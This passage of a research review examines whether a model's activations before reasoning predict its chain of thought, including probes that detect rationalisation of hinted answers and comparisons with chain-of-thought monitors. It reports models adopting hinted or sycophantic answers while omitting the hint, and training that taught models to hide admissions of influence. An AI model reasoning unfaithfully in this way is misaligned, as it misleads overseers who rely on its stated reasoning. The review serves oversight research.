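Suppose a model gives 64 direct answers to the strawberry question, of which 48 are 2 and 16 are 3, and its reasoning arrives at 3. The deviation is

D = (48 × 1 + 16 × 0) ÷ 64 = 0.75

The guesses also disagree with each other, and entropy measures how much:

H = −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.81 bits

Entropy is 0 when all the guesses agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two answers. If all 64 guesses had been 2, the deviation would have risen to 1 while the entropy fell to 0. If 48 guesses had been 3 and 16 had been 2, the entropy would still be 0.81 bits, but the deviation would be only 0.25. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove more generally that even knowing the entropy at every step of the reasoning isn't enough to determine which answers are likely.

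The distinction matters for prediction because deviation depends on the final answer. With the same 48 guesses of 2 and 16 of 3, D is 0.75 if the model later concludes 3 and 0.25 if it concludes 2. Nobody can sort questions by deviation until the model has finished reasoning, and by then the length of the chain is known, so Dang and colleagues' correlation explains long chains after the fact. A prediction made before the reasoning starts can use only the guesses and their spread.

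One could try to forecast the deviation by averaging over the answers the model might reach:

expected D = Σ p₀(a) × D(a)

Here p₀(a) is again the chance of ending in answer a, and D(a) is the deviation in that case. If the model concludes 3 in 90% of rollouts and 2 in the others, the expected deviation is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. But researchers estimate p₀ by sampling complete chains, whose lengths they could measure directly. A probe could avoid this sampling only if the pre-reasoning state already encoded which answer the reasoning will reach. It often doesn't when the first guess is wrong, because a model that had already computed 3 would probably have guessed 3. The state could still encode that guesses about this kind of question tend to be unreliable. That would help with a forecast, but it would be hard to distinguish from a plan to reason for a long time.

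### What the spread predicts

Wan, Jia and Li (2025) come closest to testing whether the spread of a model's initial probabilities predicts its reasoning, in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They calculated the probability that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave each option of a multiple-choice question before any reasoning, and treated lower entropy in those probabilities as higher confidence. With Mistral-7B on common-sense questions, low entropy went with shorter reasoning that more often supported the option the model already favoured. Answers changed more when entropy was high.

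This looks like the opposite of the letter-counting result, where a confident wrong guess gives the highest deviation and the longest chains. The two results are compatible if deviation and chain length depend on whether the reasoning can contradict the guess. A model that spells out "strawberry" will find three Rs whatever it guessed. On a common-sense question, it can usually find some argument for its first choice, so it writes the argument and stops. The reasoned answer then matches the guess, and the deviation is low even if both are wrong. Confidence would therefore predict short reasoning on common-sense questions and, when the guess is wrong, long reasoning on letter counting.

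Wan and colleagues also tested whether a model is more likely to keep a confident guess when it reads reasoning that contradicts it. They took a chain of thought written by one model and gave it to another, choosing cases in which the chain had enough information to support a different option from the second model's first guess. When OLMo2-7B read Mistral-7B's reasoning about common-sense questions, it adopted the chain's answer 50% of the time if its own guess had been confident, 64% if moderately confident, and 78% if weak. With the roles reversed, the figures were 51%, 72% and 83%. Here the spread, measured in advance, does predict whether the model will abandon its guess.

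Wan and colleagues note as a limitation that these models write one short argument and don't go back over it as reasoning models do. They also calculated the correlation between entropy and length from averages over groups of questions with similar entropy. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual questions, so the correlation can be strong even if entropy predicts length poorly for any single question.

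For reasoning models, the nearest evidence concerns whether to reason at all. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) made models answer before reasoning and let them skip the reasoning if the answer's entropy was low enough. On GPQA Diamond, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 skipped reasoning on 27% of the questions and scored 48.0%, against 47.5% when it always reasoned. Its score fell to 19.2% when it never reasoned, so skipping reasoning on a random 27% of questions should have lowered the score by about 8 points. The entropy therefore identified questions on which reasoning made little difference. A 1.5-billion-parameter version skipped reasoning on 43% of the same questions, and its score rose from 24.8% to 28.3%. But on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the smaller model skipped reasoning on 11% and fell from 83.8% to 82.6%, not much better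 than the 1.7-point loss expected from random skipping. Tan and colleagues describe this group of methods as unstable.

*Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with a rule that used the model's confidence to decide when to reason. Qwen3-8B reasoned on 50.8% of queries although its direct answer was right, and on another 24.7% the reasoning corrected a wrong answer. It skipped the reasoning and answered correctly on only 7.0%. For GPT-OSS-20B, the shares were 26.5%, 29.9% and 27.2%, in the same order. The paper attributes Qwen3-8B's poor result to confidence scores that didn't match its accuracy.

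All of this assumes that the model doesn't reason within its direct answers. When Tan and colleagues closed a 32-billion-parameter model's thinking section for it, the model wrote an average of 13,933 tokens on AIME 2025 problems, more than the 11,155 it wrote when allowed to think. It had evidently moved its reasoning into the answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found the same tendency in six models whose thinking mode was switched off, and it was weakest on yes-or-no questions and strongest on open-ended ones. Dang and colleagues' prompts make this less likely because they end in "Answer:" or "The answer is:", and their tasks require only a number or an option. On a question that needs a paragraph, 64 supposedly direct answers might contain a good deal of reasoning, and their spread would no longer describe the model's state before it reasons.

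The letter-counting data would allow a cleaner test, because each question already has 64 guesses and a full chain of thought from a reasoning model. One could sort the questions by the entropy of their guesses, without using the final answer, and check whether the chains of thought differ in length. It would be better to do this separately for each majority guess, since words with a majority guess of 4 are probably longer than words with a majority guess of 2 and take more tokens to spell out.

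## Predicting that the reasoning will justify a hinted answer

A model's first guess can conflict with a hint in the prompt as well as with its own reasoning. Suppose a model leans towards option A and the prompt mentions an expert who favours B. The model may stay with A, or it may switch to B and write a chain of thought that argues for B without mentioning the expert. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin tried to predict such switches from the model's activations before it wrote any reasoning.

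### One question with several hints

As in other hint tests, the model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. It then answers the same question once for every option, each time with a hint towards that option. Suppose the question is which planet has the most known moons. The correct answer is Saturn, but the model's answer without a hint is Jupiter. With hints, the model might respond as follows.

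| Hinted option | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | Jupiter | Aligned |
| Saturn | Saturn | Motivated |
| Uranus | Jupiter | Resistant |
| Neptune | Jupiter | Resistant |

In a motivated case, the hint changes the model's answer to the hinted option. In a resistant case, the model keeps the answer it gave without the hint, although the hint points to another. In an aligned case, the hint points to the answer the model gave without it. Occasionally a model switches to an option other than the hinted one, and that response gets no label.

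The labels depend neither on which answer is correct nor on how the model argues. The hint towards Saturn, for example, produces a motivated case even though it corrects a mistake. For two of their three kinds of hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin removed chains that contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so in most of the remaining motivated cases the hint changed the answer and the chain didn't openly mention it. The chain for Saturn might be a rationalisation, or the hint might have led the model to an argument that it then found convincing. The essay *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that unfaithful chains are often not purely post-hoc rationalisations, and that models may leave a fact out simply because mentioning it has no benefit. The indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured also suggest that hints often work through the reasoning.

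The first kind of hint, which Mirtaheri and Belkin call sycophancy, presented an option as the one an expert favoured. A consistency hint put the option in an earlier reply by the model, and a metadata hint put it in a tag named "correct-choice". Consistency hints changed the most answers and metadata hints the fewest. But after a consistency hint, the user next asks the model to explain its reasoning, so a model that defends the earlier reply is doing roughly what the user wants. The word filter also didn't apply to these chains, and some may refer openly to the earlier reply.

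The questions came from MMLU, AQuA (algebra problems), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. Models resisted hints most on AQuA and switched answers most on CommonsenseQA, perhaps because it is clearer that a hint is wrong when a calculation contradicts it than when common sense does. The three models were Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, but only Qwen3-8B ran in a thinking mode, so only its results concern a reasoning model. Each model could write at most 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model that thinks at length.

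### A probe that learns which directions matter

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate probe for each combination of model, dataset and hint type. They used a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a method from *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). An RFM predicts the label of a new activation from the labels of similar activations, and repeatedly adjusts how it measures similarity. It works in four steps.

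1. Calculate the similarity of each pair of activations x and x′ with the kernel K(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)) ÷ L).
2. Fit a predictor f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x), where x₁ to xₙ are the training examples and the weights α come from ridge regression, which penalises large weights.
3. At each training example, calculate the gradient ∇f, which measures how much the prediction changes as the activation moves in each direction. Replace M with the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.
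4. Return to the first step with the new M, for ten rounds in all.

The matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards the distance between two activations, and L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For example, suppose two activations differ by (3, 4) and L is 10. If M counts both directions equally, their distance is 5 and their similarity is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. If the second direction does not affect the label, its weight in M shrinks towards zero, so the distance falls towards 3 and the similarity rises towards 0.74.

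According to *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), an RFM is especially useful when the label depends on only a few directions in the data in a way a linear probe can't capture. Here the RFM usually beat a linear probe, most clearly before the reasoning, but linear probes worked better for Llama after the reasoning.

### What the probes predicted

Before the model began reasoning, the probes distinguished motivated cases from all the others with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82, averaged over datasets or over hint types. These scores are from the last layer, and earlier layers generally did worse. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, which appears to be a forerunner of the study, also reports that probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could predict early in the chain of thought whether the model would follow a hint.

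Mirtaheri and Belkin then compared the probes with a CoT monitor, a second model that reads the chain of thought and judges what drove the answer. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, received the hinted prompt, the whole chain of thought, the final answer and a description of the hint. It rated from 0 to 1 whether the reasoning model would have answered differently without the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin left out the resistant cases, because anyone who can see the hint and the final answer can identify those.

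Before the reasoning began, the probes distinguished motivated from aligned cases about as well as the monitor did after reading all of the reasoning. At the end of the chain, the probes did much better than the monitor for Qwen and Gemma and slightly better for Llama. In one published example, Qwen answered A to a science question but switched to B when a metadata tag favoured B. The monitor classified the answer as not motivated by the hint, while the probe gave the case a score of 0.954.

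The comparison with the monitor overstates how useful the early probe would be as a warning, because it includes only cases in which the model chose the hinted option, and nobody knows which cases those are until the model has answered. The range from 0.65 to 0.82 is for the harder task of giving a warning before then.

### Conflict or rationalisation?

In the example about moons, the model gives the hinted answer whether the hint points to Jupiter or Saturn, but it would have answered Jupiter without a hint. A probe could separate these two cases by detecting whether the model's own guess differs from the hint, without detecting any plan to justify the hinted answer. The guess also differs from the hint in resistant cases, so to exclude them a probe also needs some sign of which answer the model will give, such as how confident it is in its guess.

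The model may store its guess and the hint separately, without representing whether they disagree. Suppose one number in its activations is 1 if it leans towards A and −1 if it leans towards B, and another is 1 if the hint points to A and −1 if it points to B. Guess and hint agree at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and disagree at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two pairs, so a linear probe fails, but an RFM can learn the pattern by comparing the two numbers. This would explain the RFM's advantage before the reasoning, but other nonlinear patterns could produce the same advantage.

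A probe might also succeed by recognising questions on which the model is easily swayed. Suppose that on 50 of 100 four-option questions the model follows every hint, and on the other 50 it never changes its answer. A probe that detects only which group a question belongs to would give all four versions of the question the same score. With ties counted as half, its AUROC would be 0.75 for separating motivated cases from aligned ones and 0.90 for separating motivated cases from all others. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained and tested on different questions, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because signs of an uncertain answer can carry over to new questions. A probe on the unhinted prompts would show how much of the score comes from the question alone, but they don't report this control. The same problem has undermined at least one other probe for sycophancy.

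Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, did run a control of this kind. They took problems that a model had got wrong, added a hint towards the correct answer, and kept the chains in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. They then trained probes to distinguish these chains from ones in which the model had solved a problem unaided. Probes at the end of the chain reached an AUROC of 0.752 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.835 for Qwen-2.5-7B, while probes given only the question reached 0.646 and 0.664. The two groups contained different problems, so the probes could rely on difficulty more than they could in a paired design, but the question clearly accounts for part of the score.

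The Llama probes trained on hints seem to have learned something about unfaithful reasoning beyond question difficulty. Angdembay and colleagues also tested them on wrong answers whose reasoning human annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful. The hint-trained probes averaged 0.616 across layers, while question-only probes trained on the same labels scored below chance, at 0.413. The same transfer failed for Qwen with hints on maths problems. All these probes read the activations after the reasoning was complete.

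### How fair the comparison with the monitor is

The probes learned from thousands of labelled examples. On MMLU alone, 3,200 questions with four hints each give 12,800 hinted prompts before filtering, a fifth of which were used to choose the probe's settings. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, is a small and now dated model, and it received a definition of "motivated" but no examples. Removing chains with words such as "expert" is a reasonable way to test whether activations contain information missing from the text, but it also removed the monitor's easiest cases, which makes the monitor look worse than it would in practice.

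A better monitor could do well without finding any clue in the chain of thought. Suppose the model gets 80% of four-option questions right without a hint. The hinted option is then correct in 80% of the aligned cases, but in only about 7% of the motivated cases if the model is equally likely to follow any hint that contradicts its unhinted answer. Someone with an answer key could get an AUROC of about 0.87 by flagging every case where the hinted option is wrong. A monitor strong enough to solve the questions could do the same, and so could a probe, if the model's activations encode whether the hinted option is plausible.

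Mirtaheri and Belkin also don't report a text classifier trained on the same labels as the probe. In the study by Angdembay and colleagues, a trained text classifier reached 0.611 on Llama's chains and 0.751 on Qwen's. The probes did better, but only by about 0.08 for Qwen.

The labels also have weaknesses. As in Young's study, the models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable token, so each prompt had exactly one chain and one answer. Even so, a model's switch to another answer on a close question may have had nothing to do with the hint's content. Angdembay and colleagues, who sampled their chains, gave Llama one more try, without a hint, at the problems with supposedly hint-driven answers, and it solved 59% of them.

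Explicit hints also make the task somewhat artificial. The monitor had the hint and its location, and anyone with that information can delete the hint and run the model again. With greedy decoding, the second run gives the label exactly. A probe would be more useful for detecting influences that nobody has identified, but Mirtaheri and Belkin tested each probe on the kind of hint it was trained on. They note that the results may not extend to subtler biases or to tasks other than multiple choice.

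### Where the hinted option is readable

Another set of probes predicted which option the hint favoured. At the last token of the chain of thought, their accuracy was above 86% for Qwen and Gemma and lower for Llama, compared with a chance level of 20% or 25%. Accuracy stayed high when the model had rejected the hint, so the probes weren't just detecting the final answer.

In one setting, Qwen on MMLU with an expert hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin found that accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the chain, fell almost to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 at the end. They suggest that the model re-engages with the hinted option as it approaches its answer.

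The high start is unsurprising, since the hint comes at the end of the prompt. The hint may still have mattered during the dip, because the model could still retrieve it from the prompt, as in the tool-call study. Near the end, the model has to choose a letter, and it may retrieve every letter that the prompt singled out, including one it is about to reject. The late rise therefore shows that the hint is present again, but not that it decides the answer.

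A behavioural test suggests a similarly early start. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model 50 grade-school maths problems, with and without the correct answer as a hint. They interrupted each chain of thought every 30 tokens and made the model answer five times from that point. At least four of the five answers first matched the model's eventual answer after a median of 73% of the chain without the hint and 3% with it. But the hint stayed in the prompt, so the model could copy it when forced to answer immediately, and might still have relied on its own working when left to finish.

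### Agreement that develops during the reasoning

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, disputes that the prompt settles whether a model will agree with a user. The study covers Falcon-H1R-7B, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Adding a wrong suggestion to a question didn't reliably change their answers on its own, so Duszenko used five-turn conversations in which the user first expresses uncertainty or a personal stake. In one, the user says a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, for four sentences. In the fifth it mentions the tsunami and begins to lean towards the user's suggestion.

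To find such turning points, Duszenko sampled 20 continuations after every sentence and calculated

importance of a sentence = accuracy of continuations from just before it − accuracy from just after it

A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by at least 50 percentage points. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, these anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the chain of thought. A probe at the last token of the prompt had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 55% to 68%, depending on the model. At the end of the anchor sentence, this rose to between 73% and 78%. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it.

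Duszenko's early scores are closer to Mirtaheri and Belkin's than that conclusion suggests. If a probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width in both classes, Mirtaheri and Belkin's AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 61% to 74%, which overlaps Duszenko's range. For the smallest model, Duszenko's probe was right 68% of the time at the end of the prompt and 77% at the anchor, so most of the signal was there before the reasoning began.

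The prompt probe's task may also have been impossible. If the task was to distinguish anchor sentences from neutral sentences in the same chains, no probe at the end of the prompt could have done it, because all the sentences in a chain follow the same pre-reasoning state. A fairer test of Duszenko's prompt probe would be to use it to predict whether the whole response ends in agreement.

The number of anchors is also hard to reconcile with the idea that one sentence commits the model. Duszenko counts 1,462 sycophantic anchors in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but only about 140 of its 509 responses contain a strong anchor of any kind, so the responses with sycophantic anchors average at least ten each. By the formula, the importance scores of all the sentences in a chain add up to the accuracy at the start minus the accuracy at the end, which can't exceed 1. Ten drops of 0.5 are therefore possible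 only if accuracy also rises by a total of at least 4 between drops. Either the model's leaning swung back and forth many times, or the scores don't mean quite what the formula implies.

Even so, if one sentence can move the odds by 50 points, the prompt hadn't fixed the outcome. As with refusals, the prompt may set the odds of agreement, and an early sentence may then determine whether a particular rollout agrees. Mirtaheri and Belkin's greedy decoding would hide this because it gives only one rollout per prompt.

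### Testing and using the signal

Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't change any activations, so they can't say whether the features their probes detect cause the switch. Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) come closer to a causal test in *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*. They found directions linked to faithfulness in the middle and late layers of thinking models, and report that steering along them recovered monitorability in up to 46% of cases with side effects below 5%. This suggests that a direction in the activations can affect what the reasoning discloses, but it doesn't show whether the state before the reasoning makes a model follow a hint. One could test that by replacing the state with the one from the unhinted prompt, but the model might switch anyway because later tokens can still attend to the hint.

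Larger models also encode whether an answer depended on a hint, at least after they have given the answer. *Telling FIBS* (2026) gave models questions with an answer key in view, then asked whether they would have given the same answers without it. Across models including Kimi K3 and the larger Nemotron-3 models, one probe flagged 53% to 97% of the deceptive replies and 0% to 7% of the honest ones. Keeping the original reasoning in the context improved detection for Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3, though the difference was negligible for some probes on Kimi K3.

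Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, used a linear probe as a training signal. The probe read the last token of the hint, before any reasoning, and predicted whether the hint would raise the probability of the hinted answer by more than a set amount. When the probe predicted an influence, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B acknowledged the hint only 29% and 23% of the time, respectively. Hong and colleagues then rewarded models for chains of thought that agreed with the probe. Agreement rose, but removing the hint still changed the models' outputs about as often as before, so the training had mainly changed what the models reported.

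For Qwen3-8B, the largest part of this improvement came from the model no longer mentioning hints that the probe had classified as having no influence. If the probe misclassified some of those hints, the training taught the model to leave out true admissions of a hint's influence.

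## Measuring conflict between beliefs, sources and values inside a model

A probe that predicts whether a model will follow a hint need not detect any conflict between the hint and the model's own answer. Other researchers have tried to measure conflict directly, but they use "conflict" to mean several different things, not all of which are states of the model.

### What counts as a conflict

Suppose a prompt contains two leaflets about a museum, one giving its opening year as 1911 and the other as 1921. This contradiction is in the prompt and doesn't depend on the model. If the prompt contains only the 1921 leaflet and the model learned 1911 in training, the prompt contradicts the model's memory. The model's memory may also be inconsistent because the training data contained both years. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026)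 calls this intra-memory conflict and measures it by how much the model's sampled answers vary in meaning.

None of these cases requires both years to be active in the model at once. The model might copy 1921 from the leaflet without retrieving 1911, or retrieve 1911 and ignore the leaflet. Internal conflict requires the model to encode both answers at comparable strength.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, studied six kinds of contradiction within the input, including outdated facts, misinformation and opposing opinions. They paired conflicting inputs with consistent ones and applied linear probes to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the prompt, before any output. For most kinds, the probes separated the two versions with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Contradictions about dates became detectable at earlier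 layers than the other kinds, and those that required several steps of inference became detectable in later layers. The probes may have relied partly on wording, which necessarily differs between the two versions.

A contradiction between documents can be readable from a model's activations even when those activations already favour one side. Yang and colleagues also compared the activation at the last token of a prompt containing all the documents with the activations that each document produced alone. The combined activation was consistently closer to that of the document that came first. Although the contradiction was readable, the model answered only 19.5% of the questions about dates correctly.

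### Objective and effective conflict

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, give the two situations separate names. An objective conflict exists when the sources available to a model contradict each other, whatever the model does with them. An effective conflict exists at a particular step of the reasoning when the model is relying on incompatible facts at that step. The first doesn't guarantee the second:

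P(effective conflict at step t | objective conflict) < 1

The researchers tested three models of 7 to 11 billion parameters that reason about images, and collected more than 7,500 chains of thought. Each input contained one contradiction, between the image and the text, the image and the model's learned knowledge, or the text and that knowledge. For example, a photograph of a blue banana would contradict what a model has learned about bananas. A language model then marked the passages in each chain that showed a conflict. Depending on the model, 78% to 90% of the chains had at least one such passage, but these passages made up only 4% to 7% of the tokens.

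The probe classifies the activation at each token during the reasoning as "no conflict" or one of three types of conflict. When the researchers scored each passage by its highest-scoring token, a linear probe reached an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99. The results for single tokens were much weaker. In the reported breakdown, the probe missed 46.6% of the conflict tokens and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. In a chain of 1,000 tokens with 50 conflict tokens, it would therefore catch about 27 and raise about 107 false alarms, so only about one flag in five would be correct. Scoring whole passages avoids much of this problem, but it relies on passage boundaries that the annotating model supplied, which a live monitor wouldn't have.

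The labels also come from the written output, so the annotator would mark no conflict if a model resolved one internally without writing about it. The probe has therefore learned to recognise conflict that appears in the text at about the same moment, rather than to forecast it.

Tang and colleagues also checked whether the most common conflict label in each chain matched the contradiction in the input. For conflicts between the text and learned knowledge, it matched every time in two of the models. But that was the only type that didn't involve the image, so the probe may have detected the kind of task rather than the conflict. The probe was less accurate at separating the two types involving the image, and in one model it labelled 25% of image-text conflicts as conflicts between the image and learned knowledge.

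The probe was still useful for controlling the models. When the researchers favoured next tokens that the probe classified as conflict-free, the measured conflict rate on image-text contradictions fell from 10% to 2% in one model. Obvious errors fell by about 30%, according to a separate language model. Pushing a model towards the more reliable source worked much better than pushing it towards the less reliable one.

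### A score for two competing beliefs

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, score conflict by how strongly a model encodes each of two answers. In their main example, they tell the model that the capital of France is New York and then ask it for the capital. They call the model's representations of "Paris" and "New York" beliefs, meaning only that these representations guide the output, whether or not the model treats them as true.

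To test whether an activation encodes Paris, the researchers copy it into a separate run of the same model, where it replaces the last word of the neutral prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the text that follows mentions Paris, they count the answer as present. They repeat this across layers. Write φ(i, b) for the share of layers at token i from which they can recover answer b. The conflict at that token is

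c(i) = φ(i, b₁) × φ(i, b₂) × (1 − |φ(i, b₁) − φ(i, b₂)|)

and the conflict score of a chain is the average of c(i) over its tokens. If both answers are recoverable from 80% of the layers, c = 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64. If one is recoverable from 80% and the other from 20%, c = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.064. Two evenly matched but faint answers, at 20% each, score only 0.04, so the score depends more on strength than on balance.

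The score averages a signal taken during the written reasoning, so the full score is available only at the end. It may also partly reflect the text itself, because a chain that discusses both Paris and New York at length is likely to encode both.

For the conflict test, the researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B 300 factual questions, each with a false claim and an instruction about whom to trust if the claim conflicted with the model's knowledge. They compared the 100 chains of thought with the lowest conflict scores to the 100 with the highest, and repeated the test on Qwen3-4B. Both models are instruction-tuned and reason because they are prompted to. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

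| Instruction | Llama, low conflict | Llama, high conflict | Qwen, low conflict | Qwen, high conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the user | 39% | 53% | 28% | 41% |
| Prioritise own knowledge | 11% | 7% | 35% | 30% |

A third model, Gemma-3-27B, always adopted the user's answer when told to prioritise the user, so its results couldn't vary with conflict.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues suggest that the models track their internal conflict and follow the instruction more closely when conflict is high. The rise in the first row is weak evidence for this, because a chain can get a high score only if the false answer is strongly encoded, and a model is more likely to choose a strongly encoded answer anyway. If that explained the rise, the rates in the second row should have risen too, but they fell. Llama's fall, however, is only four answers in 100, which could easily be chance. Testing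 both rows together gives better evidence. The effect of conflict differed between the two instructions (p = 0.039), including among questions that fell into the same conflict group under both (p = 0.003).

They also raised the conflict artificially by taking questions that Llama had answered correctly and adding activations for both answers throughout the reasoning, while keeping the text fixed. The final answer flipped in 10.3% of cases when the instruction favoured the user and in 1.4% when it favoured the model's own knowledge. This is a causal result, but the two groups weren't equally stable to begin with. A model that answered correctly after being told to prioritise the user had already gone against its instruction, so it may have been close to switching.

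In another experiment, the researchers amplified only the answer that the model hadn't chosen. This flipped 28% of final answers on average, and still flipped 19% when they forced the model to reproduce its original reasoning word for word. So amplifying a competing answer in the activations can change the final answer without changing the chain of thought.

### Conflict between ethical frameworks

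A model may also have to choose between values, as when a lie would break a rule but protect someone. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained one probe on scenarios about duties (deontology) and another on scenarios about consequences (utilitarianism). For a new scenario, the probes give probabilities p(d) and p(u), and the conflict score is

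C = |p(d) − p(u)| × min(c(d), c(u)), where c = 2|p − 0.5|

A probe's confidence, c, is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and 1 at a probability of 0 or 1. With p(d) = 0.95 and p(u) = 0.10, the score is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. If p(u) were 0.50, the utilitarian probe's confidence would be 0, and so would the score.

The researchers calculated this conflict score from a single forward pass, at a point about 90% of the way through the layers. They then took a set of high-conflict and low-conflict scenarios, sampled ten choices for each, and measured the entropy of the choices. Higher conflict went with less consistent choices in Mistral-7B (r = 0.362), Qwen-2.5-7B (r = 0.290) and Llama-3.3-70B (r = 0.317). The study doesn't examine any chain of thought, so it can't show whether the score would predict one.

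The largest of these correlations accounts for only 13% of the variation in entropy. It may also be inflated, because the scenarios came from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores, and leaving out the middle tends to raise a correlation. Xu and colleagues warn that they haven't ruled out difficulty as the explanation, since harder scenarios might cause both the disagreement between probes and the variation in choices. They also found that rewording a scenario often changed the probes' predictions. Steering along the probe directions changed the model's preference for option A or B but didn't improve its ethical accuracy.

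The probes' disagreement might come from errors in the probes rather than a conflict in the model. Each probe was trained on one kind of scenario, and the researchers found that such probes still made confident predictions on other kinds, even when their accuracy was close to chance. A deontological probe's prediction on a question about consequences might therefore be confident but wrong.

### What conflict does to the written steps

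Some researchers have looked for the effects of conflict in a model's text instead of its activations. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. Step necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They tested four models on 100 examples of each of four artificial tasks. In the conflicting-cue task, a film review might praise the story and criticise the acting.

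| Task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cue | 8% | 3% | 18% | 100% |
| Conflicting cues | 28% | 35% | 30% | 99% |
| Several features | 7% | 11% | 35% | 66% |
| Arithmetic in sequence | 18% | 7% | 43% | 98% |

In DeepSeek and Claude, necessity was clearly highest when cues conflicted. Basu and Chakraborty discuss MiniMax as the exception because it depended heavily on its written steps in every task, even when the review contained a single obvious cue. GPT-OSS doesn't quite fit their account either, since its necessity was higher on arithmetic and on reviews with several features than when cues conflicted.

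They conclude that conflicting cues make models reason in earnest. But a mixed review also leaves the answer close to the borderline, where removing almost any sentence might change it. The conflict is in the input, and the test measures how much the answer depends on steps the model has already written, so it provides no signal from the activations or from before the reasoning.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examines whether a model's written reasoning changes when its answer does. Eight models answered questions alongside a document that gave a false answer. Under one prompt, the document arrived after the model's original answer, as a source the user had found. Under another, the model had to rely on its own knowledge and was warned that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it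 under the other.

After removing phrases such as "the document says", Jeripity Venkata compared the two chains in each pair using a standard measure of similarity in meaning. Similarity averaged 0.784 for pairs with opposite answers, 0.817 for pairs with the same answer, and 0.140 for chains about different questions. In one example, a document described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude partly accepted this under one prompt and rejected it under the other, but both chains mentioned the same comet and his work as a guitar teacher.

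This suggests that much of the text repeats information the model has learned and would appear whichever answer it gave. However, the measure could miss a short but decisive difference, because two paragraphs that share every fact will look similar even if one ends by rejecting the document. GPT-4o was an exception, because its reasoning changed with its answer, from citing specific facts to stating that it had no specific knowledge.

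Three of the models also exposed their hidden thinking text, which varied more than the visible reasoning across the flipped pairs, with an average similarity of 0.709 against 0.787. Most of that gap came from Gemini, which had 13 pairs, and Claude showed no gap. Jeripity Venkata infers that the hidden text is more sensitive to the decision. However, these averages cover only flipped pairs, and hidden text might vary just as much between runs that reach the same answer. The study used only text produced during or after the reasoning.

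A model can also detect a contradiction without reporting it to the user. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models documents that contradicted facts the models reliably got right without the documents. Only about a third of the models' short justifications flagged the contradiction. Gemini and two open-weight models flagged it more often in their reasoning than in the justification, while Claude did the reverse. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models flagged the contradictions in those documents least often. This evidence is again text, so it can't distinguish a conflict the model never represented from one it represented but left out.

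### From the last prompt token to the later reasoning

No published study appears to have measured a conflict score at the last prompt token of a reasoning model and then tested whether it predicts the length, reversals or outcome of the chain of thought, so there is very little evidence for such a link. Yang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues read activations before any output but didn't follow them through a chain of thought. Tang and colleagues and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured conflict only after the chain had started.

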